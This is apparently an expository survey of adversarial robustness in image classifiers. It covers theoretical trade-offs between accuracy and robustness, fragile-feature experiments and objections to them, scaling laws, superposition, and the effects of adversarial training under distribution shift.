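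An exact fit to noisy data can still be robust. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy training labels and still have nearly the best possible robust error, as long as the perturbations are moderate. This is probably compatible with Peng and Yang's result, because their argument depends on training inputs being within the adversary's reach, and they point out that high-dimensional inputs have more room to lie far apart. A classifier also only has to match the sign of a wrong label, whereas an exact regression fit has to reproduce the full error in the label.

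## Whether an adversarial perturbation is a kind of misspecification

The reader who asked Narang whether an adversarial perturbation is a misspecification could have meant three things. The altered inputs might count as a new distribution that the model class was never meant to fit. The class might be correctly specified for ordinary inputs but contain no predictor that withstands an attack. Or the training objective might be wrong, because the best predictor of the observed data is vulnerable to perturbation. None of these makes the class misspecified for ordinary inputs, but each can happen, and they call for different remedies.

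### An attack as the worst of many shifts

If an adversary alters every input and the labels stay the same, the altered inputs and their labels form a new distribution. Let $\mathcal U_\varepsilon$ be the set of all distributions the adversary can produce in this way. Then

$$\text{robust error of } f=\max_{Q\in\mathcal U_\varepsilon}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[f(x)\neq y\big].$$

Training for robustness is therefore a case of distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over a stated set of distributions. *Adversarial Robustness for Latent Models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2024) mentions a related adversary who shifts the whole distribution within a limited Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance is how far the inputs must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. With a limit of 0.1, this adversary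 could move a tenth of the inputs by 1 and leave the rest alone, but an adversary who can move each input by at most 0.1 could not.

An attack on a fixed model is a distribution shift, but the worst distribution depends on the model, so nobody can collect data from that distribution in advance.

Whether the class is correct on the altered inputs is a separate question. In the Fourier example, the class is still correct, because the constant function remains right wherever the adversary moves the input. That attack is therefore only a covariate shift.

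### Correct classes with no robust member

The second possibility occurs in the model with binary inputs, where thresholding withstands perturbations that defeat every linear classifier. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites a bound of the form

$$(\text{robust risk})+(\text{ordinary risk})^{\gamma}\ \ge\ 1$$

for a restricted class of classifiers. As the ordinary risk of a classifier in that class approaches 0, its robust risk has to approach 1.

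Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, describe two similar theoretical constructions from earlier work. Both add a faint signal to each input that encodes its label. A classifier that uses this signal is perfectly accurate until an adversary overwrites the signal. A robust classifier is hard to obtain in one construction because it requires a complex model, and in the other because learning it requires a lot of computation.

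A class that is too small in this way can reasonably be called misspecified, as long as one adds "for the robust task". The right remedy is then a richer class, as it is for a straight line fitted to a parabola.

### A best predictor that is fragile

A richer class does not help if the best predictor is fragile. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the best predictor can be fragile, using a simple distribution. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 weak features each have mean $0.03y$ and independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. A single weak feature is almost useless because it has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time.

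Given the label, the features are independent, so their contributions to the log-odds add up:

$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)}=2.94\,x_1+0.06\sum_{j=2}^{10{,}001}x_j.$$

The first coefficient is $\log(0.95/0.05)$ and the second is twice 0.03. A logistic model with linear log-odds is therefore exactly correct. Its parameters are identifiable because no feature is a combination of the others, and the model has no latent variables.

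The weak features together contribute 18 on average in favour of the right label, with a standard deviation of 6. The strong feature contributes only 2.94, so the weak ones nearly always decide the outcome. Now let an adversary move each weak feature by up to 0.06. Moving all of them against the label turns the average contribution from +18 into −18:

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
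|---|---|---|
| Best predictor, using all features | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| Weak features only | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the adversary reduced the margin of a classifier with the true weights by only a quarter. Here the adversary can shift each weak feature by twice that feature's signal, so the true weights themselves make the classifier vulnerable.

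Tsipras and colleagues prove that this holds for every classifier. After the attack, the weak features of a positive example have the same distribution as those of an unattacked negative example. An attacked positive example whose strong feature matches its label therefore looks the same as an unattacked negative example whose strong feature doesn't, so a classifier that labels the negative example correctly must mislabel the positive one.

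To put numbers on this, let $A$ be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose strong feature is right, and $B$ its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Then

$$\text{ordinary error}=0.95A+0.05B,\qquad \text{accuracy under attack}\le 0.05A+0.95B.$$

Accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the ordinary error, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The best possible accuracy under attack is 95%, which a classifier can achieve using only the strong feature.

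More data from the same source can't help, because the fitted weights only get closer to the fragile ones. A larger class can't help either, because the bound covers every classifier. The data also fully determine the model. So none of the three proposed causes (too little data, a misspecified class, and data that cannot reveal the structure) explains this failure. It also differs from the Fourier example, where many functions fitted equally well and training produced a bad one.

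A different objective does help. Tsipras and colleagues show this for a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to leave a margin between the classes, in a setting where the weak signal is slightly stronger. Minimising the ordinary loss gives over 99% ordinary accuracy and under 1% under attack. Minimising the worst-case loss makes the classifier ignore the weak features, because a unit of weight on a weak feature adds less to the average margin than the adversary can take away.

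Adding attacked examples to the training data can have the same effect. If half of the training examples had their weak features moved by 0.06 against the label, the weak features would have the same distribution in both classes and so carry no information about the label. The logistic model would still be correctly specified, and its best parameters would use only the strong feature. This remedy changes what the training data represent while keeping the same model class.

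One could argue that the attacked input belongs to the other class, because among natural inputs that look like a typical attacked one, that label is more common by odds of about three million to one. Someone who saw only the altered features would be right to guess it. Robust error counts that guess as a mistake because it keeps the original label by definition. The same issue arises for images that a perturbation turns into something else. Whether to keep the original label depends on the use. A spam filter should still catch a spam message after its sender has padded it with innocent words, however rare such spam used to be. The training data don't include this requirement, so the developer has to build it into the objective.

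### Predictive but fragile features in images

Ilyas and colleagues argue that real image data resemble this example. They define a feature as any function $f$ of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an adversary does its worst:

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

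With a perturbation of 0.06, these two numbers are 0.90 and 0.84 for the strong feature above, and 0.03 and −0.03 for a weak feature. The weak feature is therefore useful but not robust.

Nobody can list the features that a neural network uses, so Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by altering training sets. In one experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a new class for it, and perturbed the image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class. They then labelled the image with the new class. Nearly every label in the resulting training set looks wrong to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

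The model classified 63.3% of test images correctly when the new classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing. When each class was always changed to the same wrong class, it classified 43.7% correctly. The second result is more informative, because relying on the visible content of the images would then have consistently led to wrong answers. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with fixed ones.

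The same procedure works in the example with 10,000 weak features. If we flip every label and move the weak features by 0.06 to match the new label, the best predictor for this training set gives the strong feature a negative weight and the weak ones their usual positive weights. It classifies 99.4% of ordinary inputs correctly.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features. They took a network that had undergone adversarial training and built a new image for each training image. Starting from an unrelated photograph, they adjusted the pixels until the network's internal representation matched that of the original. The new image should then contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network. The perturbations in this table are total distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

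| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack, 0.25 | Under attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

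Ordinary training therefore produced a partly robust network when only the data were changed. This network was still much less robust than the one used to create the images, so the data are probably only part of the explanation.

Fragile features would also explain why a perturbation designed for one network often fools another, since both learn the same features from similar data. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images, the designs that learned most were also the ones that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often.

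### Objections to the feature account

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), one of several responses to these experiments in the journal *Distill*, describes perturbations that fool one network but have nothing to do with useful features. The method searches for a change that pushes the target network towards the wrong class while ten other networks still predict the right one. With changes of at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, these perturbations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but led a newly trained network to the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time. For standard perturbations, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with the new perturbations, the resulting network classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 23.7% with standard ones.

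Nakkiran also constructed a problem whose data have no fragile direction. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A network trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted nearly all the labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data. The fragility comes from fitting noisy labels, an effect Peng and Yang analyse, rather than from the best predictor.

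Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that adversarial examples can also come from such defects. But they claim that fixing the defects would not be enough, because standard attacks also exploit patterns that help to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on the same distinction between adversarial inputs that use fragile features and "adversarial bugs" that do not.

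The mislabelling experiment may instead work because the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, as Wallace (2019) argues in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, each labelled with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace concludes that learning from wrong labels doesn't require perturbations.

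Engstrom and colleagues answer that the leaked information is knowledge of useful features, such as a green background that suggests a frog. They also point out that the labels in Nakkiran's version agree with the first network's predictions just as well, yet the new network learned almost nothing useful for ordinary images. This comparison is the best evidence that standard perturbations contain something predictive, because only the perturbations differ.

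The definition of a fragile feature has problems too. Nakkiran objects that every distribution has fragile features by this definition, because any robust feature can be redefined on inputs that never occur so that a small perturbation gives it a wrong value. In a related construction, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) adds a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one. The sum counts as useful and fragile, although only its robust part predicts anything. But such a sum could not explain the 43.7%, because the perturbation would flip only the useless part, and a network trained on the result would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class.

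Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the fragile features are. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they rebuilt images from an ordinary network and from a robust one, but they used the images to train networks in other ways, such as filling in hidden patches. In contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, CIFAR-10 images with robust features gave 79% of the accuracy of the original images. Those with fragile features gave 43%, and only 31% in the least favourable of the four training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. That may be true, but training a network to predict labels still rewards the use of any shortcut that predicts them.

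### The cost in accuracy

If the best predictor is fragile, a robust one must be less accurate on unaltered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues observed this drop on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on unaltered images, while adversarial training against changes of 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255 gave 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. On small training sets, adversarial training could instead improve accuracy on unaltered images by supplying extra varied examples, especially for handwritten digits.

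This loss of accuracy has persisted. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 percentage points, for a mild attack on CIFAR-10, to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

Such a gap would be expected if the best predictor were fragile, but a shortage of data or an imperfect training method could also produce it. Carmon and colleagues raised both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by adding 500,000 photographs, so at least part of the gap there was not inherent. The theoretical cases are clearer. Kumano proves that, in the Gaussian model with different noise levels, adversarial training falls short of the best ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data.

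Fragile features can also mislead on unaltered inputs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones. Robust networks can do better on these images and still be less accurate overall, since in the example above the strong feature is also right on some inputs where the weak ones are wrong.

Fragile features don't always force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which many classifiers are perfectly accurate. Training with an ordinary loss leads to a fragile one, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly robust. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, earlier work proved more generally that when several classifiers are equally accurate, adversarial training with ever smaller perturbations approaches the one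 whose decision boundary has the smallest perimeter. In these cases, the problem is again how training chooses among equally good fits.

### Hidden structure that removes the conflict

The example with 10,000 weak features depends on their noise being independent. Suppose they were all copies of one hidden quantity with mean $3y$ and variance 1. Together they would still predict the label with 99.87% accuracy. But each copy would carry a signal of 3 instead of 0.03, so an adversary who moved every copy by 0.06 would lower the accuracy only to 99.84%.

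Javanmard and Mehrabi turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that a hidden vector $z$ with $k$ entries generates an input $x$ with $d$ entries, where $k$ is smaller than $d$:

$$z\sim\mathcal N(y\mu,I_k),\qquad x=\varphi(Wz).$$

The matrix $W$ spreads the hidden vector over the input's coordinates, and $\varphi$ is an increasing function, applied to each coordinate, whose slope never falls below some positive constant. Let $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ be the smallest factor by which $W$ stretches any direction of $z$. If the adversary can move $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total distance, and

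$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}\to 0\quad\text{as } d\to\infty,$$

then the gap between the robust and the ordinary error of the best ordinary classifier goes to 0. The classifier is then nearly optimal by both standards. They prove the same for a model in which the label depends on $z$ through a logistic or similar curve.

Suppose that $\varphi$ is the identity, that each coordinate of $x$ has noise variance 1, and that $W$ stretches all directions equally. The factor is then $\sqrt{d/k}$, so moving the input by $\varepsilon$ moves the hidden vector by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{k/d}$. If $\mu$ has length 2, the ordinary error is 2.3%. Against an adversary with $\varepsilon=1$, the robust error is 15.9% when $k=d$ but 2.9% when the input has 100 times as many entries as the hidden vector.

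The condition is stricter if the adversary can move every coordinate by $\varepsilon$, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. The numerator becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, and with equal stretching the ratio becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt k$. Adding more coordinates no longer helps by itself, because the adversary can move those too. The number of hidden dimensions has to be small compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

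Real images may have structure that allows a model to be both accurate and robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite estimates that MNIST digits, with 784 pixels, vary along only about 14 dimensions, and that CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values, vary along about 35. They also cite a result by Yang and colleagues (2020) that accuracy and robustness do not conflict when the classes are far enough apart, and evidence that the classes in several image datasets are far enough apart for the usual perturbations.

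Hidden structure makes an accurate and robust classifier possible, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Javanmard and Mehrabi show that a classifier that uses only the first coordinate remains fragile no matter how large $d/k$ is. A linear classifier can also put weight on directions in which the data never vary. This weight doesn't affect ordinary predictions, so training for ordinary accuracy need not remove it, but an adversary can exploit it. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that when $\varphi$ is the identity, adversarial training avoids this problem without knowledge of $W$, again provided that $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ grows fast enough. In simulations, three other choices of $\varphi$ gave similar results.

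Their test on images is less direct. They fitted models with 1, 10 or 100 hidden dimensions to MNIST zeros and sixes, generated new images from each model, and attacked the best classifier for those images. For one sampled image from each model, the perturbation needed to cause an error had a total distance of 22.6, 11 and 7 respectively, so the classifier was more robust when there were fewer hidden dimensions, as the theory predicts. But the generated images have low-dimensional structure by construction. They also designed the attacks against a separate neural network, and an attack aimed at the classifier itself might have succeeded with smaller changes.

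The theorem also assumes that the input is an exact function of the hidden vector. Real photographs contain small variations outside this low-dimensional structure, and if some of them help predict the label, the most accurate classifier will use them and may be fragile again. The mislabelling experiments suggest that ordinary networks rely on such patterns. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports similar patterns in medical images. Neither result shows that the best possible image classifier must use them, since another classifier might be just as accurate without them.

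## What image classifiers show about the causes of adversarial failure

In models simple enough to analyse, each cause described so far can make a classifier fragile. To find out which causes matter in real image classifiers, researchers mostly vary one aspect of adversarial training at a time.

Adversarial training looks for the parameters with the lowest average worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

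Nobody can check every allowed image, so training approximates the inner maximum, usually with projected gradient descent. This method starts from a small random change to the image. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit. After about ten such steps, training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. Each training step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as usual. Tests use a stronger attack called AutoAttack, which combines four methods. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under this attack, so a better attack may later lower the figure. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel.

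RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists two networks of the same design. The one with ordinary training has an accuracy of 94.8% on unperturbed images and a robust accuracy of zero. The one with adversarial training and 20 million synthetic images scores 92.4% and 67.3%. The same model class therefore contains far more robust networks than the one ordinary training produces, so the ordinary network's complete failure can't be explained by too small a class. The synthetic images can't account for the whole difference, because Carmon and colleagues' network still had zero robust accuracy when they added 500,000 photographs but no penalty for fragility.

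### Scaling laws for robustness

Adversarial training itself stops well short of full robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators of different quality, and training used nearly all of them only once. Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

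$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows and the second as $D$ grows, but the floor $E$ remains however large both become. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The formula accurately predicted results for two generators that were not used to fit it.

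The first term resembles the error from a model class that is too small, and the second resembles the error from too little data. Under the fitted exponents, the best way to use a larger computing budget is to increase parameters and data at about the same rate. With this allocation, the two terms make up 48% and 52% of the loss above the floor, so adding only data or only parameters soon stops helping much. The floor is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of wrong labels with any limits of the network design and training method.

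The formula also showed that the previous leading method had used too large a network for its data. With the same amount of computing, a network less than a third of the size raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. More computing and 300 million synthetic images raised it to 73.7%, compared with 71.1% for the best earlier work. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 93.7%.

Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. These predictions extrapolate a long way, since $10^{30}$ is about four billion times the number of operations in the largest training run used for the fit.

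### Attacked images that people misread

To understand the plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The people classified about 64% correctly on average, and each did at least 21% worse than on the unaltered versions. The team counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a clear picture of something else, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

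The definition of robust error assumes that no allowed change to an image alters its correct label. At this attack strength, the assumption fails for at least 7% of the test images, which can be turned into invalid images whose correct label has changed. The adversary can use these against any classifier, so one that always agreed with people would still be marked wrong on most of that 7%. More data or a larger network can't remove this part of the error, and a classifier that avoided it would be undesirable because it would have to disagree with people. Preliminary results also suggest that attacks during training create invalid images, in which case adversarial training teaches the network some wrong labels.

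Assuming people would have recognised all 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to the predicted plateau. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the attacks targeted the network rather than people, only three people judged the images, and the plateau is an extrapolation.

Most of the network's errors are still real failures. People could recognise 1,902 of the 2,629 images, and those 1,902 make up 19% of the test set. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy only to 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people.

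### The current record

Progress since 2024 has been slow. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a robust accuracy of 74.97%, the highest that no stronger attack is known to have reduced. RobustBench does not list this network and still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first. *MeanSparse* (2024) added a processing step to the trained Bartoldson network and reached 75.28%, which Bunzel still gave as the highest figure in July 2026. But RobustBench reports that an attack adapted to the added step lowers this to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

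Wu and colleagues used vision transformers, networks that relate patches of an image to one another. Their experiments help separate the causes:

| Change | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| About three times as many parameters | 71.3% | 72.2% |
| Three times as much training | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| The larger network with five times as much training | 71.3% | 75.0% |
| Synthetic images instead of the original photographs | 56.9% | 73.6% |

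The last row comes from a somewhat weaker attack and a shorter training run, but the network and the length of training were the same before and after. By far the largest gain came from changing the images. This is weaker evidence that a shortage of data was the problem than it seems, because the synthetic images involved no new photographs. They came from a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise from them, and this one was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. The original photographs therefore contained enough information for much greater robustness than adversarial training got from them directly, at least when combined with the assumptions built into the generator about how images vary.

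Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, obtained a smaller gain without synthetic images. During adversarial training, they rewarded the classifier when its internal features resembled those of a diffusion model. Robust accuracy rose from 55.3% to 57.7%, and ordinary accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. Adversarial training needs many examples, as Schmidt and colleagues argued, but a better method can partly make up for a lack of photographs.

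### Confident answers to meaningless images

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network was more than 90% confident that the image showed, for example, a cat. With an ordinary network, the resulting images still look like noise and vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Real photographs of one class vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions. The region that the network labels "cat" therefore fills almost the whole space of images, so any image lies close to it. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension, but even the best network's region had about 250.

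The method itself produces part of this correlation. The samples begin as noise, so they keep nearly all of the noise's dimensions if a small change is enough to reach the class. The result still points to a cause, because the training photographs contain no information about how to label noise. The network's labels for noise depend on its inductive bias, much as they do in the unseen regions of Zhao's argument. Adversarial training adds labels for some of the images missing from the training set, but only those close to a photograph.

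### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how networks store information. A layer with 100 dimensions can represent 100 features along directions at right angles to one another. It can store more if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The drawback is interference. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, a later layer that looks for feature $j$ reads

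$$v_j\cdot\sum_i a_iv_i=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

Suppose a layer stores 400 features as random directions in 100 dimensions. Any two directions typically have an overlap of about 0.1, positive or negative. If five other features are active at strength 1, they typically interfere with feature $j$ by about 0.2, which the network can suppress with a threshold. An adversary who can raise or lower every feature by 0.1 can choose the signs so that the interference all adds up, reaching about 3.2. Changing feature $j$ alone would shift its measured value by only 0.1. The same thing happens in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, where errors in the weights mostly cancel on ordinary inputs but add up under attack.

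Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each one is rarely active, so they could control superposition by changing how often features were active. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per unit, except for a dip when the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit, and in one example they examined closely, the ordinary network had twice the average interference of the adversarially trained one.

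The evidence from real classifiers is less direct, because nobody can yet set or measure their superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. Rebuilding it should be harder when more features share the same space. The autoencoders did this better for image classifiers that had undergone stronger adversarial training. Huang and colleagues found a similar improvement when they added synthetic images and diffusion features. Less superposition would explain these results, but the robust networks may also just represent less about each image.

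*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) gives a reason why they might. It used the same kind of small network, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, each weak feature one thirtieth as strong as a strong one. At all four activity levels tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, ordinary training made it drop none. This connects superposition to the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues, since a network that drops fragile features has fewer to store.

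However, the test was easy. The allowed perturbation had a total length of about 1 or more, while no weak feature exceeded 0.2, so an adversary could overwrite any of them. Elimadi also chose activity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. If the explanation holds for real classifiers, it weakens part of the case that superposition causes adversarial failure. Adversarial training would then both make networks more robust and reduce superposition by removing fragile features, and the autoencoder results would not show that superposition had made the ordinary networks fragile.

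The best evidence that superposition can cause fragility comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks to identify the class with the most evidence, using a layer with fewer dimensions than classes so that the classes' representations had to overlap. The networks were over 95% accurate but easy to attack. Successful attacks closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

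The same mechanism could explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network also fooled another. The rate was 98% when correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. When this layer had only two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Those attacks must have exploited something else, perhaps overlaps in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure.

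Stevinson and colleagues therefore call superposition sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. The example of Tsipras and colleagues supports the claim that it is not necessary, because the best predictor in that example is a linear classifier that uses every feature directly and is still fragile.

### Whether superposition is a lack of capacity

In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, superposition amounts to misspecification. A network with far fewer dimensions than classes can't reproduce the labelling rule exactly, even on unaltered inputs, and widening the layer stops the attacks from working.

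Ordinary image classifiers usually have more dimensions than they use. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer, and varied the weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. Even with the weakest penalty, 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's internal activity. With the strongest, only 6 did, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The same model class included networks with less crowded features, but the training rule favoured crowded ones. This is an inductive bias, as in the Fourier example of Narang and colleagues, so a larger network with the same penalty might not help.

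A network's capacity matters more when it is trained for robustness. Gorton and Lewis point out that a network that has to avoid superposition can store fewer features, which might explain why adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy and why larger networks do better under it. The scaling laws are consistent with this explanation, since their first term shrinks as networks grow. But a robust classifier may also need more capacity simply because its decision boundary is more complicated.

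### How adversarial training can harm performance under shift

Adversarial training favours features with a signal too strong for the adversary to overturn, but these features can still be spurious, meaning that they correlate with the label in the training data but do not determine it. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, water birds usually appear against water, so a classifier can score well in training by relying mostly on the background, which is a spurious feature, rather than on the bird, which is the core feature.

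Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse linear classifiers with Gaussian features of both kinds. To simplify the mathematics, they train one classifier on clean data, perturb the data to mislead that classifier, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. Full adversarial training on simulated data gave similar results.

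Suppose the core feature has mean 1 in the direction of the correct label. The spurious feature has mean 3, sometimes in the direction of the wrong label, and both have noise of variance 1. The adversary can move each feature by 0.5. The table shows how accurately the best linear classifier labels unaltered examples whose spurious feature points the wrong way:

| How often the spurious feature agrees with the label in training | Trained on clean data | Trained on perturbed data |
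|---|---|---|
| 95% | 27% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 79% | 83% |

In the first case, the attack removes half of the core signal but only a sixth of the spurious signal in most examples, so the second classifier relies almost entirely on the spurious feature. If each kind of background were equally common in the target population, the classifier's overall accuracy would fall from 63% to 50%. In the second case, the spurious feature favours the correct label by only 0.6 on average. The attack removes most of that advantage, so the second classifier relies more on the core feature.

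Wang and colleagues find that when the adversary can change each feature by up to a fixed amount, adversarial training reduces reliance on spurious features if their correlation with the label is moderate. If the correlation is very strong, it does so only when the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. Earlier work had found that adversarial training harms performance under shift when the limit is on the total size of the change. That limit lets the adversary concentrate on whichever feature the classifier relies on most, which may be the core one.

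Changing how often the spurious feature agrees with the label changes the probability of the label given both features, so it is a conditional shift. These results show that a model with higher robust accuracy can also rely more on the background, so a developer has to test separately on examples where the background is misleading. The results come from linear models and simulated data, so they don't show how often adversarial training causes this problem in large image networks.

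## Models with equal test scores that differ under shift

In the Waterbirds images, a minority of water birds appear against land, so training on them somewhat favors classifiers that rely on the bird. If every background matched its bird, a classifier that used only the bird and one that used only the background would get the same score on any test from the source distribution. A developer would have to test on shifted data to tell which one they had trained.

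### Two features that never separate

Suppose that two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each +1 or −1 and that the correct output is $y=x_1$. In every source example, $x_2$ equals $x_1$. A model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, so every model with $w_1+w_2=1$ is exactly right on the source. In the target, the features are independent and disagree half the time, so each of these models has a mean squared error of $2w_2^2$.

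Gradient descent has no way to find the right function. Because the features are equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between the weights therefore stays where it started, which is usually at random:

| Starting weights | Final weights | Source error | Target error | Target accuracy of the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.3 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 100% |
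| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 75% (guessing when the output is 0) |
| −0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 1.28 | 50% |

As in the shop that never changed its price, more source data can't help, because every source example gives the same constraint, that the weights add up to 1. A single example in which the features differ would determine the weights.

The shift is a covariate shift that introduces inputs that never occur in the source. There is no conditional shift, because $y=x_1$ holds in the target too. The failure also differs from misspecification, since the class contains $y=x_1$, and from overfitting, since the model is also perfect on fresh source data.

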